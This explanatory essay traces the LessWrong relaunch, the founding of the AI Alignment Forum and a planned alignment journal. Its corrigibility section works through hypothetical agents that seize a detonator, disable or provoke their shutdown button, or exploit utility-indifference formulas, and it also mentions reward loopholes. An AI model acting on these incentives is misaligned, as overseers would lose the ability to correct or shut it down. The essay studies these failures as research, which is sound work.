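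Trusted authors would also be able to moderate the comments under their own posts. The blogger ozymandias banned people who made them feel scared and defensive from their own blog, Thing of Things, and expected writing for LessWrong to be unpleasant if they couldn't do the same there. Jiro asked what would happen if an author made a political claim in a post and then used these powers to block criticism of it. philh's first thought was to downvote such a post. For cases where a political reply was relevant to a non-political post, philh suggested, among other options, a separate discussion for that reply.

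Habryka needed writers like ozymandias, and many of them were used to this kind of control. But Salamon had wanted a place where people could point out an error and expect the author to fix it or reply. An author who can remove objections can hide that anyone made them, and later readers can't tell from a downvote what the objection was.

### Whether people would come back

Habryka's post drew 296 comments, more than any week of the reading group. In one of the last, a commenter remarked that people like to talk about meta topics. JenniferRM was impressed by the work but thought it missed a major cause of the decline, which was the loss of lazy, insightful and unusual people who argued with one another for fun. She thought they had left partly because people with political commitments had tried to pull the site in other directions, and partly because the wider public had lost its taste for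 long arguments online. Better moderation might help with the political pressure, but software could do little about the change in public taste.

Habryka came closest to answering JenniferRM's objection in a reply to Yosarian2, who had said that LessWrong had too few posts and that a plan to filter out bad ones might leave it with almost none. Habryka wrote that people in the community were still writing plenty of good material on their own blogs, and that the site's first task was to bring it in. Habryka said new writers would follow once readers came for that material. The plan to import posts dealt with the shortage better than with JenniferRM's objection, because copying an essay does not bring along the people who used to argue in its comments.

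Alexander had recently written on Reddit that attempts to revive LessWrong dealt with the wrong problems. He thought they mainly addressed later ones, namely the site's bad reputation and the confusion over its Main and Discussion sections. In his view, Yudkowsky had a rare ability to make decision theory, metaphysics and self-help feel like parts of one philosophy, but when other people wrote about the same subjects, each reader found most of the site irrelevant. He added that these subjects attracted cranks, and that even sensible people who wrote about them found it hard not to sound like cranks.

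Habryka compared LessWrong's weaker posts to the ideas of first-year students, one of whom had told him of a plan to permanently end political corruption with a web app. He thought people had to go through this stage to learn a subject, so he wanted to keep such posts off most people's front pages without stopping anyone from writing them. His interviews with leading contributors suggested that a new user took three to six months to feel comfortable commenting often, and six to eight months to feel comfortable posting often. He also listed several people, including Muehlhauser, Salamon and Alexander, who he thought could write sensibly about Yudkowsky's subjects.

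That is a reasonable answer about the cranks but a weaker one about what held the site together. Several good writers with different interests could still produce the miscellany Alexander had described. Subscriptions would let readers choose among them, but people who follow different authors have less reading in common.

richardbatty worried about people who had never used the site at all. He wanted LessWrong to attract psychologists, political advisers and synthetic biologists, and thought that the Harry Potter story and names like "Sunshine Regiment" would put them off. Habryka answered that forums more often fail by being boring than by being strange, and that about a quarter of the people in the previous year's survey had found LessWrong through the Harry Potter story. richardbatty's main suggestion was that the team interview outsiders, and the survey could not replace this because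 it reached only people who had not been put off.

### The vote and the move

*LW 2.0 open beta live* (Vaniver, 2017) announced that the site had opened for public testing on 20 September 2017. It ran at a temporary address, lesserwrong.com, with a copy of the old site's posts and comments. Habryka had promised that users with at least 1,000 karma would eventually vote on whether the new site should take over lesswrong.com. If they voted no, the team would probably turn the old site into an archive.

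The vote came almost six months later, in March 2018. In *Leaving beta*, the team said the community should be able to look at the new site and say "no thanks", and that a majority against would stop the move. The team had decided to hold the vote as soon as the new site had all the old one's main features, and to keep improving it afterwards. One voter wanted to move later because the comment box was still seriously bad. The form did not offer that choice, so the voter left both options blank.

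Of those who voted, 87 per cent were in favour, but this is a weaker endorsement than it sounds because the site would probably have become an archive otherwise. One user still preferred the old site, where it was easier to find replies to his comments, but saw no point in keeping it because it was already dead.

The switch took place on 22 March 2018. According to the *LW migration announcement*, Trike Apps would copy the database at 6 p.m. Pacific time, and the address would lead to the new site from 7 p.m., while the latest posts were still being transferred in the background. Old links would redirect to the right pages. Vaniver had called keeping these links working Rule 0 and said the team would reject any plan that broke them. Habryka's comparison with textbooks also depended on working links, because people need to find an argument before they can build on it. Some content was lost,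 including the questions and results of old polls, and users with more than 1,000 comments could not see all of them on their own pages.

The team added each user's old karma to what they had earned on the new site. Under the first formula, a veteran with 1,000 points started with a vote worth about 4.3. The announcement said the team might adjust the weights because of this change. Without the old scores, though, people who had written for the site since 2009 would have started with the same voting weight as new users.

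### How far it recovered

LessWrong had almost stopped attracting new commenters before the relaunch. In 2021 Nuño Sempere, who evaluated several organisations concerned with humanity's long-term future, accepted the conclusion that its community had recovered. The project was also still active that September, when Habryka's team was hiring and renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure.

In 2018 CEA's *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* explained that the EA Forum's technology would reach the end of its life that year, and that the forum would move to the new LessWrong's code and keep its posts, accounts and karma. This is good evidence that the software worked and that others could maintain it, but weaker evidence about what revived LessWrong, because the EA Forum had its own audience and an organisation to run it.

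The causes are hard to separate because the team changed the software, rules, moderation and staff at almost the same time. Salamon's appeal in late 2016 provides a partial comparison, because the activity it produced soon faded on a site that nobody was able to fix. The relaunch added people paid to fix it. In the first days of public testing, several users could not log in because their password emails never arrived. The team answered most messages within half an hour, found that some mail servers were rejecting the emails as spam, and corrected the settings.

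Paid staff could have made many of these repairs on any software, so the staff probably deserve more credit than the voting formula, from which Vaniver expected only a small benefit. Copying posts from blogs is the design choice most likely to have mattered, because it filled the site before new writers arrived. There was also new material, including Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Growing interest in AI must also have brought in readers and writers regardless of the voting system, especially once posts from the AI Alignment Forum began to appear on LessWrong.

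The recovery did not settle JenniferRM's objection. Years later, sunwillrise complained in *sunwillrise's Shortform* that the comments felt stilted and no longer led to long, fruitful conversations with new ideas, even when the subject was not AI. sunwillrise also listed writers who had gone quiet or spent their time elsewhere, starting with Muehlhauser, who had not been seriously active for seven years.

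## The AI Alignment Forum from 2018

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers discuss how to make powerful AI systems pursue goals that are good for people. The LessWrong team built it in 2018 on LessWrong's new software, and it replaced the IAFF. Only members can post there freely, but everything on it also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can reply.

### Replacing the IAFF

Raymond Arnold, who had worked on the relaunch of LessWrong, announced a closed test of the new site on 10 July 2018 in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*. He wrote that the IAFF was difficult to maintain and that its design made it hard for new researchers to join in. He also thought its focus on agent foundations, one approach to making AI safe, had become too narrow, and he wanted agent foundations researchers to talk to people trying other approaches.

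On the first day, participants in MIRI's summer fellowship spent the day writing up their ideas, and so many posts appeared that a reader asked whether this would be the usual rate. A similar exercise the year before had produced about two posts. Several readers complained that they couldn't digest so many at once, and one thought each post would have had more discussion if the organisers had spread them out.

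People who wrote mathematics had more serious complaints. On the IAFF, an article was plain text with formulas between dollar signs, so an author could write it in another program and paste it in. In the new editor, changing a copied formula also changed the original, and vice versa, but the second change appeared only after saving. The user who discovered this also pointed out that parts of these posts would later go into papers, so authors needed to be able to copy long passages back out. By the launch in October, authors could switch to a plain-text editor that accepted formulas.

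Oliver Habryka announced the launch on MIRI's blog on 29 October, in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. His team and MIRI had imported everything from the IAFF and arranged for its old links to redirect to the new copies. They emailed contributors about the transfer and planned to close the old site within weeks. The import was especially important because researchers had used the IAFF for short posts on results they had not written up as papers.

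### How outsiders took part

A member's post appeared on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong at the same time. Only members could comment on the Alignment Forum copy, and their comments also appeared on LessWrong. Anyone with a LessWrong account could comment on the LessWrong copy, but those comments stayed there unless somebody promoted them to the forum. During the July test, only administrators could promote comments. From the launch, any member could promote a comment or a whole post, and its author could then reply to members who commented on it. If members often promoted and voted for someone's work, the site would recommend that person to the moderators as a possible member.

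The IAFF had hidden an outsider's contribution from the public until two members approved it. Under the new rules, everyone on LessWrong could read such a contribution immediately, and a single member could move it to the forum.

The forum also had its own karma, based only on votes from people with voting rights there. LessWrong displayed it in smaller type next to the ordinary score, so readers could tell when a post was popular with the general public but not with researchers. One LessWrong user hated this and asked the team to "at least hide our lack of worth from us". Another hoped that everyone could eventually define their own karma by choosing whose votes to count, which would make the forum's score one option among many.

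Outsiders could have work posted on the forum without becoming members. In August 2020 a researcher began summarising papers on interpretable machine learning, the study of why trained systems give the answers they do. Owen Shen joined in, and by April 2021 the two had covered 70 papers. Their long post appeared on both LessWrong and the forum, but the moderators refused to make the researcher a member. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, the researcher described the process as long and opaque. The forum's rules let non-members discuss their own work there if members had promoted it, but not comment freely on anyone else's.

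An administrator answered the complaint on LessWrong. The team accepted almost no applications and did not reply to them, but considered them when it next sent invitations. The administrator admitted that the team could probably have made this clearer.

The forum had between 50 and 100 members when it opened, and *Welcome & FAQ!*, which the team published in 2021, gave the same range. By then several hundred people had written for the forum, so most contributors were probably not members. The FAQ told professional alignment researchers that even really great work did not guarantee membership. Several existing members first had to be excited about a person's work, partly because every new member would be able to promote other people's posts.

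This arrangement relied on members to notice good work on LessWrong and promote it. One member admitted doing so pretty haphazardly. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a person about to take over promoting posts and adding members said that nobody had been paying active attention to either for a while. A new member asked why they had been admitted, because other people wanted to know what it took.

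In August 2021 the team began to let non-members submit work directly. Each submission appeared on LessWrong immediately, and the administrators promised to decide within three days whether to add it to the forum and to give at least a sentence of explanation if they rejected it. They could read the LessWrong discussion before deciding, so a contribution that several members were already arguing about had a good chance of being accepted.

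### Embedded Agency

The forum opened with three sequences for newcomers to the field, released at about one post a day. One of them, *Embedded Agency* by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, was an introduction to MIRI's research. It compares Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, a robot. Alexei is outside the game and affects it only through the controller. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is too small to hold a complete model of it, and other things in it can damage or alter her. AIXI, the ideal agent that much of MIRI's work started from, is in Alexei's position. Garrabrant and Demski divide Emmy's difficulties into four groups: making decisions, modelling a world that contains her, building successors or helpers she can trust, and keeping parts of her own mind from working against her. Most of MIRI's six topics from 2014 fit into these groups.

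One of their examples is a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. An agent that knows its own program tries to prove what it would get by taking each. Suppose it finds a proof that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, so it takes the five. The statement it proved is then true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, and the agent did not take the ten. The agent ends up with the smaller bill without having believed anything false. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that some agents of this type would find such a proof. Alexei doesn't have this problem because he doesn't need to prove theorems about himself. MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter* listed a recent forum post that offered a solution using a type of oracle.

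### Iterated Amplification

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, compiled *Iterated Amplification* mostly from posts on his blog. He thought developers might reach human-level AI with methods they already had, mainly neural networks trained on a lot of data, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this prosaic AI and wanted a safety method that would work on it. His plan was for a person and many copies of an AI assistant to train a better assistant. He compared this to AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search through possible continuations finds better ones. Training then teaches the network to suggest the better moves directly, and the cycle repeats. The program went from random play to playing better than any human. DeepMind could check that each cycle had helped because Go has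 a winner, but a team of people and assistants working on a hard question may have no such check.

The sequence also deals with mistakes that multiply as the team grows. If a team consults 100 assistants and each has a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. One remedy is to replace each assistant with three copies and follow the majority. Two of the three must then fail together, which has a probability of

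$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx 0.0003,$$

and the chance of a failure somewhere in the team falls to about 3 per cent. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Copies with the same training will probably make many of the same mistakes, and a vote does nothing about those.

### Value Learning

Rohin Shah was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group in Berkeley. In *Value Learning*, he collected posts by himself and others on whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. This would be easier if people always chose what was best for them. They don't, so the machine has to separate a person's goals from the mistakes they make in pursuing them. Stuart Armstrong showed that behaviour alone can't settle this. Let $R$ be a person's goals, and let $p$ be a way of choosing that always picks the best action for whatever goals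 it is given, while $q$ always picks the worst. Then

$$p(R)=q(-R).$$

Someone who buys ice cream every day may like it and choose well, or may hate it and choose as badly as possible. Both descriptions always predict the same purchases. The second is hardly more complicated, so a preference for simple explanations won't rule it out either. Programmers have to supply some assumption about how people make mistakes, and if it is false, the machine will learn the wrong goals.

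Shah also questioned whether an advanced AI would be a maximiser, an assumption that Steinhardt had disputed in 2013 and that the reading group had argued over in its week on paperclips. The usual argument is that an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, so a very capable agent will act as if it maximises expected utility. Shah replied that every agent does this in some sense. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to the exact history in which it twitches that way and 0 to all others. The argument therefore doesn't show that a capable AI would gather resources or resist being switched off, and anyone who expects that has to explain why the AI would have a goal that calls for it.

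This matters for the paperclip stories but doesn't refute them. As Shah also discussed, people might build goal-directed machines on purpose because they are useful.

### What the forum considered central

The three sequences came from researchers at MIRI, OpenAI and CHAI, so MIRI's programme was now one of several on the site that had replaced MIRI's own. All three sequences were mainly arguments about future machines, but they concerned different kinds of machine. Garrabrant and Demski wanted to understand any agent that is part of its world, while Christiano started from the neural networks that companies were already training.

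During testing, the team asked invited users how often they wanted to see various types of post. The scale ran from 1, for once a year, to 5, for a third of everything they saw. The 34 replies are in the 2021 FAQ:

| Type of post | Average |
|---|---|
| New theory of the kind done at MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine-learning research of the kind done by safety teams at OpenAI or DeepMind | 4.2 |
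| Informal discussion of research methods and assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations of earlier work | 3.7 |
| Formal work with a doubtful connection to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Forecasts of general AI | 2.2 |
| Interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |

Machine-learning research scored almost as high as theory, and with so few replies the difference could easily be chance. The IAFF's organisers had discouraged general advances in machine learning and non-technical philosophy. These users also wanted plenty of informal argument about methods. They had little interest in forecasts, which had filled a week of the *Superintelligence* reading group. The survey reached only people the team had invited, so it is better evidence of whom the team wanted on the site than of what the field wanted.

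The sequences remained the recommended starting point for years. By 2021 the FAQ had added a fourth, *AGI Safety from First Principles*, by Richard Ngo. A reader who became interested in alignment late that year commented under the FAQ that they had taken its advice literally and started with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency* because it was first on the list. They found it a confusing introduction, and didn't realise for some time that there was anything important to read beyond the four. Someone else complained that the list had nothing on interpretability. A team member agreed that it was out of date and offered to use any replacement paragraph that readers sent in.

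### A forum instead of a journal

The founders thought that a new field would once have needed a journal or conference to develop common standards, but that a well-designed forum could now do this better. Authors could publish immediately and link to one another's work, and votes from many readers would serve as a form of peer review. The forum would also collect the field's work in one place, where new researchers could read it.

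In just under three years, the forum's users wrote about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to the 2021 FAQ. That is about two posts a day, or five times the IAFF's rate in 2015. The 34 people in the survey had expected to write about one post and three comments a day between them. The actual totals were well above that, but they include other people's contributions. The team doesn't seem to have published a later count.

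These figures are less encouraging as evidence of peer review. Posts average 4.5 comments each, and a comment may be a correction, a question or a word of thanks. Nobody has a duty to check a post, so if a proof gets no objections, a reader can't tell whether ten experts have checked it or none has. Karma doesn't help much, since members can vote for an argument because they like its conclusion.

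*An Alignment Journal*, written by people now planning a journal, makes a similar case. It accepts that online work spreads very quickly and that a few pieces get deep scrutiny, but argues that most get no thorough expert review unless they are very popular. Universities regard forum comments as informal, so an academic who spends a week checking someone's post gets no professional credit. Funders and researchers in neighbouring fields also have trouble identifying the best work because they don't know whose approval counts.

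Restricted membership makes the last problem worse. Existing members decide whose work appears and, in practice, who joins them, so a style of research that none of them recognises could be left out without anyone examining it. The moderators restricted membership because they had promised researchers a site where nearly everything was worth reading, even if it left out some good work, and an open forum could not have offered that.

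Existing journals and conferences were not obviously better for this kind of work. The journal's planners say that traditional journals are slow and often don't know the alignment literature, while machine-learning conferences favour improved performance over understanding and use hurried reviewers. A theorem about an agent that nobody can build would have trouble at either. Without the Alignment Forum, such work in 2018 would often have received no review.

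### The Alignment Journal

Jess Riedel, a physicist, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency, lead the journal project. They chose a journal over a conference because they wanted to publish throughout the year and to use reviewers from other disciplines.

They plan to pay those reviewers. In one version of the scheme, the fee in dollars for a review is

$$F=m(100+20p)+100w+300a,$$

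where $p$ is the number of pages without appendices, $m$ is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and $w$ is the number of weeks by which the reviewer beats a four-week deadline. The last term is for a reviewer who also writes a "reviewer abstract", with $a$ equal to 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, earns $600. An excellent one, finished two weeks early and with the abstract, earns $1,500.

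For papers under ten pages, the formula pays more for handing in a review three weeks early than for writing an excellent one. Excellence doubles the basic fee, which adds $200 for a five-page paper, while handing in the review three weeks early adds $300. The team offered the formula as a starting point and expected to adjust it or stop paying reviewers if the payments had bad effects.

A reviewer abstract describes a paper's contributions, its weaknesses and who should read it. It would appear beside the authors' abstract, and the authors could withdraw the paper if they and the editors could not agree on the reviewer abstract's wording. On the forum, readers have to gather this information from a long exchange of comments, which may not contain it.

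The team tried both ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. It offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the abstract, which cost about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly and there was very little conflict over the abstracts, but reviewers were slower to continue the discussion after the conference. This is a weak test of payment, because the conference had its own deadlines and the team had not yet paid anyone when it described the results.

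The journal would cover only part of what appears on the forum. *The Alignment Journal* requires that a paper's main claim still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Theorems and precise conceptual arguments qualify, and experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. The editors expect to reject most benchmark papers and reports of findings about the internals of a single model. They also want negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, which a researcher might once have posted briefly on the IAFF.

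Some philosophical work is harder to place. A reader of the first *An Alignment Journal* post, who thought most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical, asked whether the journal would take very abstract and speculative philosophy. The team replied that it was still discussing this. The scope it later published includes moral philosophy but requires conceptual arguments to be "precise enough to be wrong".

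Several people from the older venues are involved. Vanessa Kosoy is a senior editor and Christiano is an adviser. The first advisers also included Marcus Hutter, who defined AIXI. They should help the editors find reviewers who know the literature, but the editors would also need many reviewers from outside those venues to answer the charge of insularity. Some of the people involved do come from outside, such as Andrew Saxe, a neuroscientist at University College London, and Benjamin Van Roy, an engineer at Stanford.

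The founders of the Alignment Journal also listed ways it could fail. It might become a bottleneck where people compete for status, add to the noise in the field, or waste researchers' time. They promised to publish figures on how long reviews took and how satisfied authors were, and to continue only if the community's response was good.

The journal is meant to work alongside faster forms of publication. Authors must put each paper on a recognised preprint server before submitting it, so other researchers can read it during review. A post on the Alignment Forum alone would not be enough. The forum's future is uncertain, since one of the people running it has written that they might rename it, start a broader forum, or close it and let others fill the gap.

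By September 2026 the journal had eight senior editors, seven advisers and first-year funding from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools donations. The editors had begun inviting submissions of selected papers for review and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

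## Did the venue change how research was done?

Between 2014 and 2018 people on these sites did mostly theory-first research and very few experiments. The sites could have encouraged this by keeping experimenters out, treating experimental subjects as off-topic, favouring formats that suit arguments better than results, or rewarding clever reasoning with votes and membership. Finding a lot of theory on a site doesn't show that any of these mattered, because people who already preferred theory might have chosen the site that welcomed it. A researcher who changed methods after moving from one venue to another would be better evidence.

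The claim also covers only a small group of people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, engineers testing self-driving cars in 2015 were doing AI safety too. They worked mostly by experiment, and few had reason to read LessWrong.

### The venues compared

Machine-learning conferences are in the last row for comparison.

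| Venue | Who could post | Topics | Form | What earned approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong before 2017 | Anyone with a little karma | Reasoning, AI and much else, but little politics | Essays, links and comments | Upvotes from any user |
| *Superintelligence* reading group | Grace wrote the posts, and any user could comment | That week's pages of the book | Short replies to prompts | Upvotes and replies |
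| IAFF | Members, and outsiders whose work got two Likes | MIRI's research problems | Short posts, often with proofs | Likes from members |
| Arbital | Volunteers, though Yudkowsky wrote most alignment pages | Mostly mathematics and alignment | One page per concept, open to revision | Little, since the team never built the planned rewards |
| Personal blogs | The owner | Anything | Anything | Links and regular readers |
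| AI Alignment Forum | Members, and others whose work a member promoted | Alignment by any method | Posts and sequences | Members' votes |
| Machine-learning conferences | Anyone, if reviewers accepted the paper | Learning systems | Papers, usually with experiments | New methods and measured results |

Only the IAFF had a rule that discouraged general work on machine learning, and LaVictoire softened it soon after the launch. LessWrong and the blogs had no such rule, yet few people reported experiments on trained systems there. Empirical work there took other forms, such as Grace's comparison of forecasts and her history of explosives. The IAFF's rule therefore can't be the main reason for the lack of such experiments.

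The comment format and the upvote system probably mattered more, and because of them experiments could be rare even if the venues didn't exclude them. Someone could write a counterexample in a comment in an evening, while training a neural network could take weeks and cost money, and both earned the same kind of upvote. People with good experimental results also had more reason to publish them at a conference, because a conference paper, unlike karma, helps in getting an academic job.

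### One problem in several places

People discussed corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let its makers correct it, at nearly all of these venues. Comparing those discussions can show what differed between venues when the problem was the same.

Some of the mathematics started with Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagined somebody with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

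Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined a version of this idea in a very small model. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent sees which and acts again. The programmers have two utility functions, which are formulas that score outcomes. $U_N$ is their first attempt to write down what they want, and may contain mistakes. $U_S$ rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two so that the agent

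- shuts down when somebody presses the button,
- doesn't try to prevent this,
- doesn't try to cause it,
- builds other agents only if they obey the button too, and
- otherwise pursues $U_N$.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and there is an even chance that somebody will press the button. If shutting down is worth 0, leaving the button alone is worth 5 on average. If disabling it uses up 1, doing so is worth 9, so the agent disables it. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15, and the agent does better by behaving so badly that somebody is sure to press it. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. If it wins the lottery, normal operation becomes worth more than 10, and it again has an incentive to disable the button.

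Utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically. If $a$ is the agent's first action, then

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if somebody does,}\end{cases}$$

where

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a].$$

The first term of $f$ adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Whatever the agent does first, its expected utility is then the same whether or not somebody presses the button. It still shuts down when somebody does, because $f$ doesn't depend on its second action and only $U_S$ affects that choice.

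Soares and colleagues used a coin toss to show why this isn't enough. Under $U_N$, heads is worth 10 and tails 0. The agent can either watch the coin or build an arm that presses the agent's shutdown button if the coin lands tails. For simplicity, suppose that shutting down is worth 0 under $U_S$ and that nobody else touches the button.

| First action | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
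| Watch the coin | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 10, as compensation for the press | 10 |

Once the arm exists, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The formula gives the agent that amount on tails as well. The arm has no effect on the coin, but the agent prefers to build it because the formula then compensates the agent for bad luck as if the luck had been good. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

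The formula also gives the agent no reason to make the machines it builds obey the shutdown button. Suppose an agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Under $U_N$, the project is worth 100 if the machinery doesn't respond to the button, and 99 if the agent spends a little time making it respond. Even if $U_S$ assigns minus a million to machinery that keeps running after a shutdown, $f$ cancels that penalty exactly, so the agent compares 100 with 99 and leaves the machinery uncontrolled.

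Soares and colleagues found no formula that met all five conditions, and thought researchers might have to give up utility maximisation altogether. They also rejected the more obvious fix of adding penalties for deception, because the agent would still look for ways to mislead people that the penalties didn't cover. They compared this fix to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil.

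This paper appeared at a workshop at AAAI, a large academic AI conference. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced its acceptance in October 2014. Armstrong had a second paper at the conference, *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which considered agents that learn their values and might manipulate the learning process. He solved the problem for agents that assign probabilities to different utility functions, but added that nobody yet knew how to build general agents with the features his solution needed. Both papers were as theoretical as anything on the IAFF, so moving to an academic conference did not by itself lead to experiments. Work on the problem has continued at AAAI, where Nayebi (2026) restated the same five conditions at another workshop in January 2026.

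On LessWrong, which had no rule requiring mathematics, a commenter replied to the paper's difficulties with another formula. It gives the agent credit in both cases for how well the other would have gone:

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N+\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid do(\text{press})] & \text{if nobody presses the button,}\\ U_S+\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid do(\text{no press})] & \text{if somebody does.}\end{cases}$$

The word "do" means that somebody sets the button by hand without affecting anything else. With this change, the agent on the building site makes its machinery obey, since the penalty of a million now counts even if nobody presses the button. The commenter thought the formula seemed to meet all the paper's conditions but wasn't very confident. Taken literally, the formula still fails in the coin example. Setting the button by hand leaves the coin at even odds, so the agent with the arm gets 10 on heads and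 5 on tails, an average of 7.5. Watching is still worth only 5, so the agent still builds the arm.

The IAFF had more of this work, mostly by Armstrong. *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015), which covers posts up to three days after the public launch, lists 12 posts by him and three by Fallenstein. None of the summaries mentions an experiment. One of Armstrong's posts deals with a machine that answers questions about the future and might change the future by answering. He suggested using a chaotic event beyond the machine's control to occasionally stop it from printing anything, and asking it to predict what would happen in that case. In another post he imagined a machine that will find out tomorrow whether to maximise or minimise some quantity. Today it has no reason to push the quantity either way, so it only gathers resources.

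The short form of these posts made it easy to publish corrections and dead ends. In one, Fallenstein explained that the AAAI paper did not exactly reflect Armstrong's method, which avoided the exact failure in the paper but still made an agent "do stupid things". In another, Fallenstein asked whether a more complicated way of combining the two utility functions would work, and found that the question was not quite well-formed. A workshop would probably not have accepted either post as a paper.

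Arbital's *Utility indifference* generalises the button to any switch that changes an AI from one goal to another. The AI has to want to keep the switch working without wanting anyone to use it or to leave it alone. The page connects this problem with value learning, since an AI that changes its goal after an observation is doing a very simple version of value learning. This suited an encyclopaedia, because readers interested in either value learning or off-switches could arrive at the same page.

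On his blog, Paul Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, which takes whatever action its overseer would rate highest, instead of trying to combine two utility functions. An overseer would be unlikely to approve of an arm that presses the button on tails. He thought a machine with even a rough understanding of people could infer that they want to be able to correct it. Another researcher later called this "preference-learner-corrigibility", to distinguish it from the "button-corrigibility" of the 2015 paper. Christiano's agent might have learned something wrong about people that nobody can see, whereas the loophole that Soares and colleagues' agent finds is in a formula everyone can inspect.

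The venue affected how long and how finished the work was. It had little effect on Armstrong's method, since he reasoned from imagined agents in an institute's report, at an academic conference and in a dozen forum posts. Christiano made a larger change by taking a different approach, which his blog gave him room to develop for years. He did not need the blog to think of it, since he had also worked on MIRI's mathematics and posted on the IAFF.

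### Papers for machine-learning researchers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016. Its six authors included Christiano, Chris Olah, and two of Yudkowsky's critics from October 2013, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident. The robot might break things while crossing a room, find a loophole in its reward, behave badly when nobody had time to check its work, try something dangerous in order to learn, or fail in a place unlike the one where it had trained.

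"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" contains no experiments, and some of its examples would have fitted easily into the reading group. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision, much as Yudkowsky's diamond agent would take over its webcam. But Amodei and his co-authors also suggested experiments on each problem that people could try with existing systems. They wanted machine-learning researchers to work on the problems, and those researchers needed something to test. They were not trying to satisfy reviewers, since they released the paper as a preprint, which needs no reviewer's approval.

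A year later Christiano, Amodei and four others did an experiment of this kind in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watched two clips of a machine's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to give every moment of behaviour a score that would explain these choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total scores of the two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is

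$$P=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

With scores of 3 and 1, the model gives the first clip about an 88 per cent chance of being chosen. The machine then trained to get higher scores, the person compared some new clips, and the network updated its scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip without anyone writing a formula for one, using about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

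The researchers also found a failure that probably nobody would have predicted. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on endlessly. People therefore had to keep correcting the program as it learned. This was useful evidence about correction, but it didn't bear on the problem in the AAAI paper. Soares and colleagues had pointed out that it is easy to make a weak agent shut down, and that difficulties begin when an agent can consider disabling the button or manipulating the people near it. A Pong program can't consider either, so the experimenters had changed both the method and the question being studied.

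Christiano is the closest example of a researcher who changed methods after changing venues. On his blog he argued about imagined agents, and in the 2017 paper he reported experiments on trained ones. But he had also joined OpenAI, where he had computers, engineers and colleagues who ran such experiments for a living. The conference may have influenced how he and his co-authors presented the work, but he needed resources like these to do it.

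### Machines, mathematicians and money

A simpler explanation for the lack of experiments is that there was little to experiment on. Testing a shutdown button on a 2014 program would have taught researchers little, because the program would have just shut down. The preference experiments also depended on combining neural networks with trial-and-error learning, which had only recently begun to work well on video games.

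The lack of machines to experiment on explains much of the theory written in 2014. It explains less of the theory written in 2016 and 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had started safety experiments and half of MIRI's team still worked on agent foundations. That half had another reason, which was that results from weak systems might not carry over to strong ones. The researchers running experiments had not shown that they would.

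A second explanation is the people MIRI recruited. Before the IAFF opened to the public, MIRI was already inviting mathematicians to workshops and had finished the corrigibility paper. It then built the forum to suit the method it had already chosen, so the forum's rules can't have caused that method. They could have helped preserve it, though, by making it harder for an experimenter to change the members' minds. LessWrong also helped MIRI find people, as when Garrabrant met Demski at a local meet-up, and these recruits brought their habits with them.

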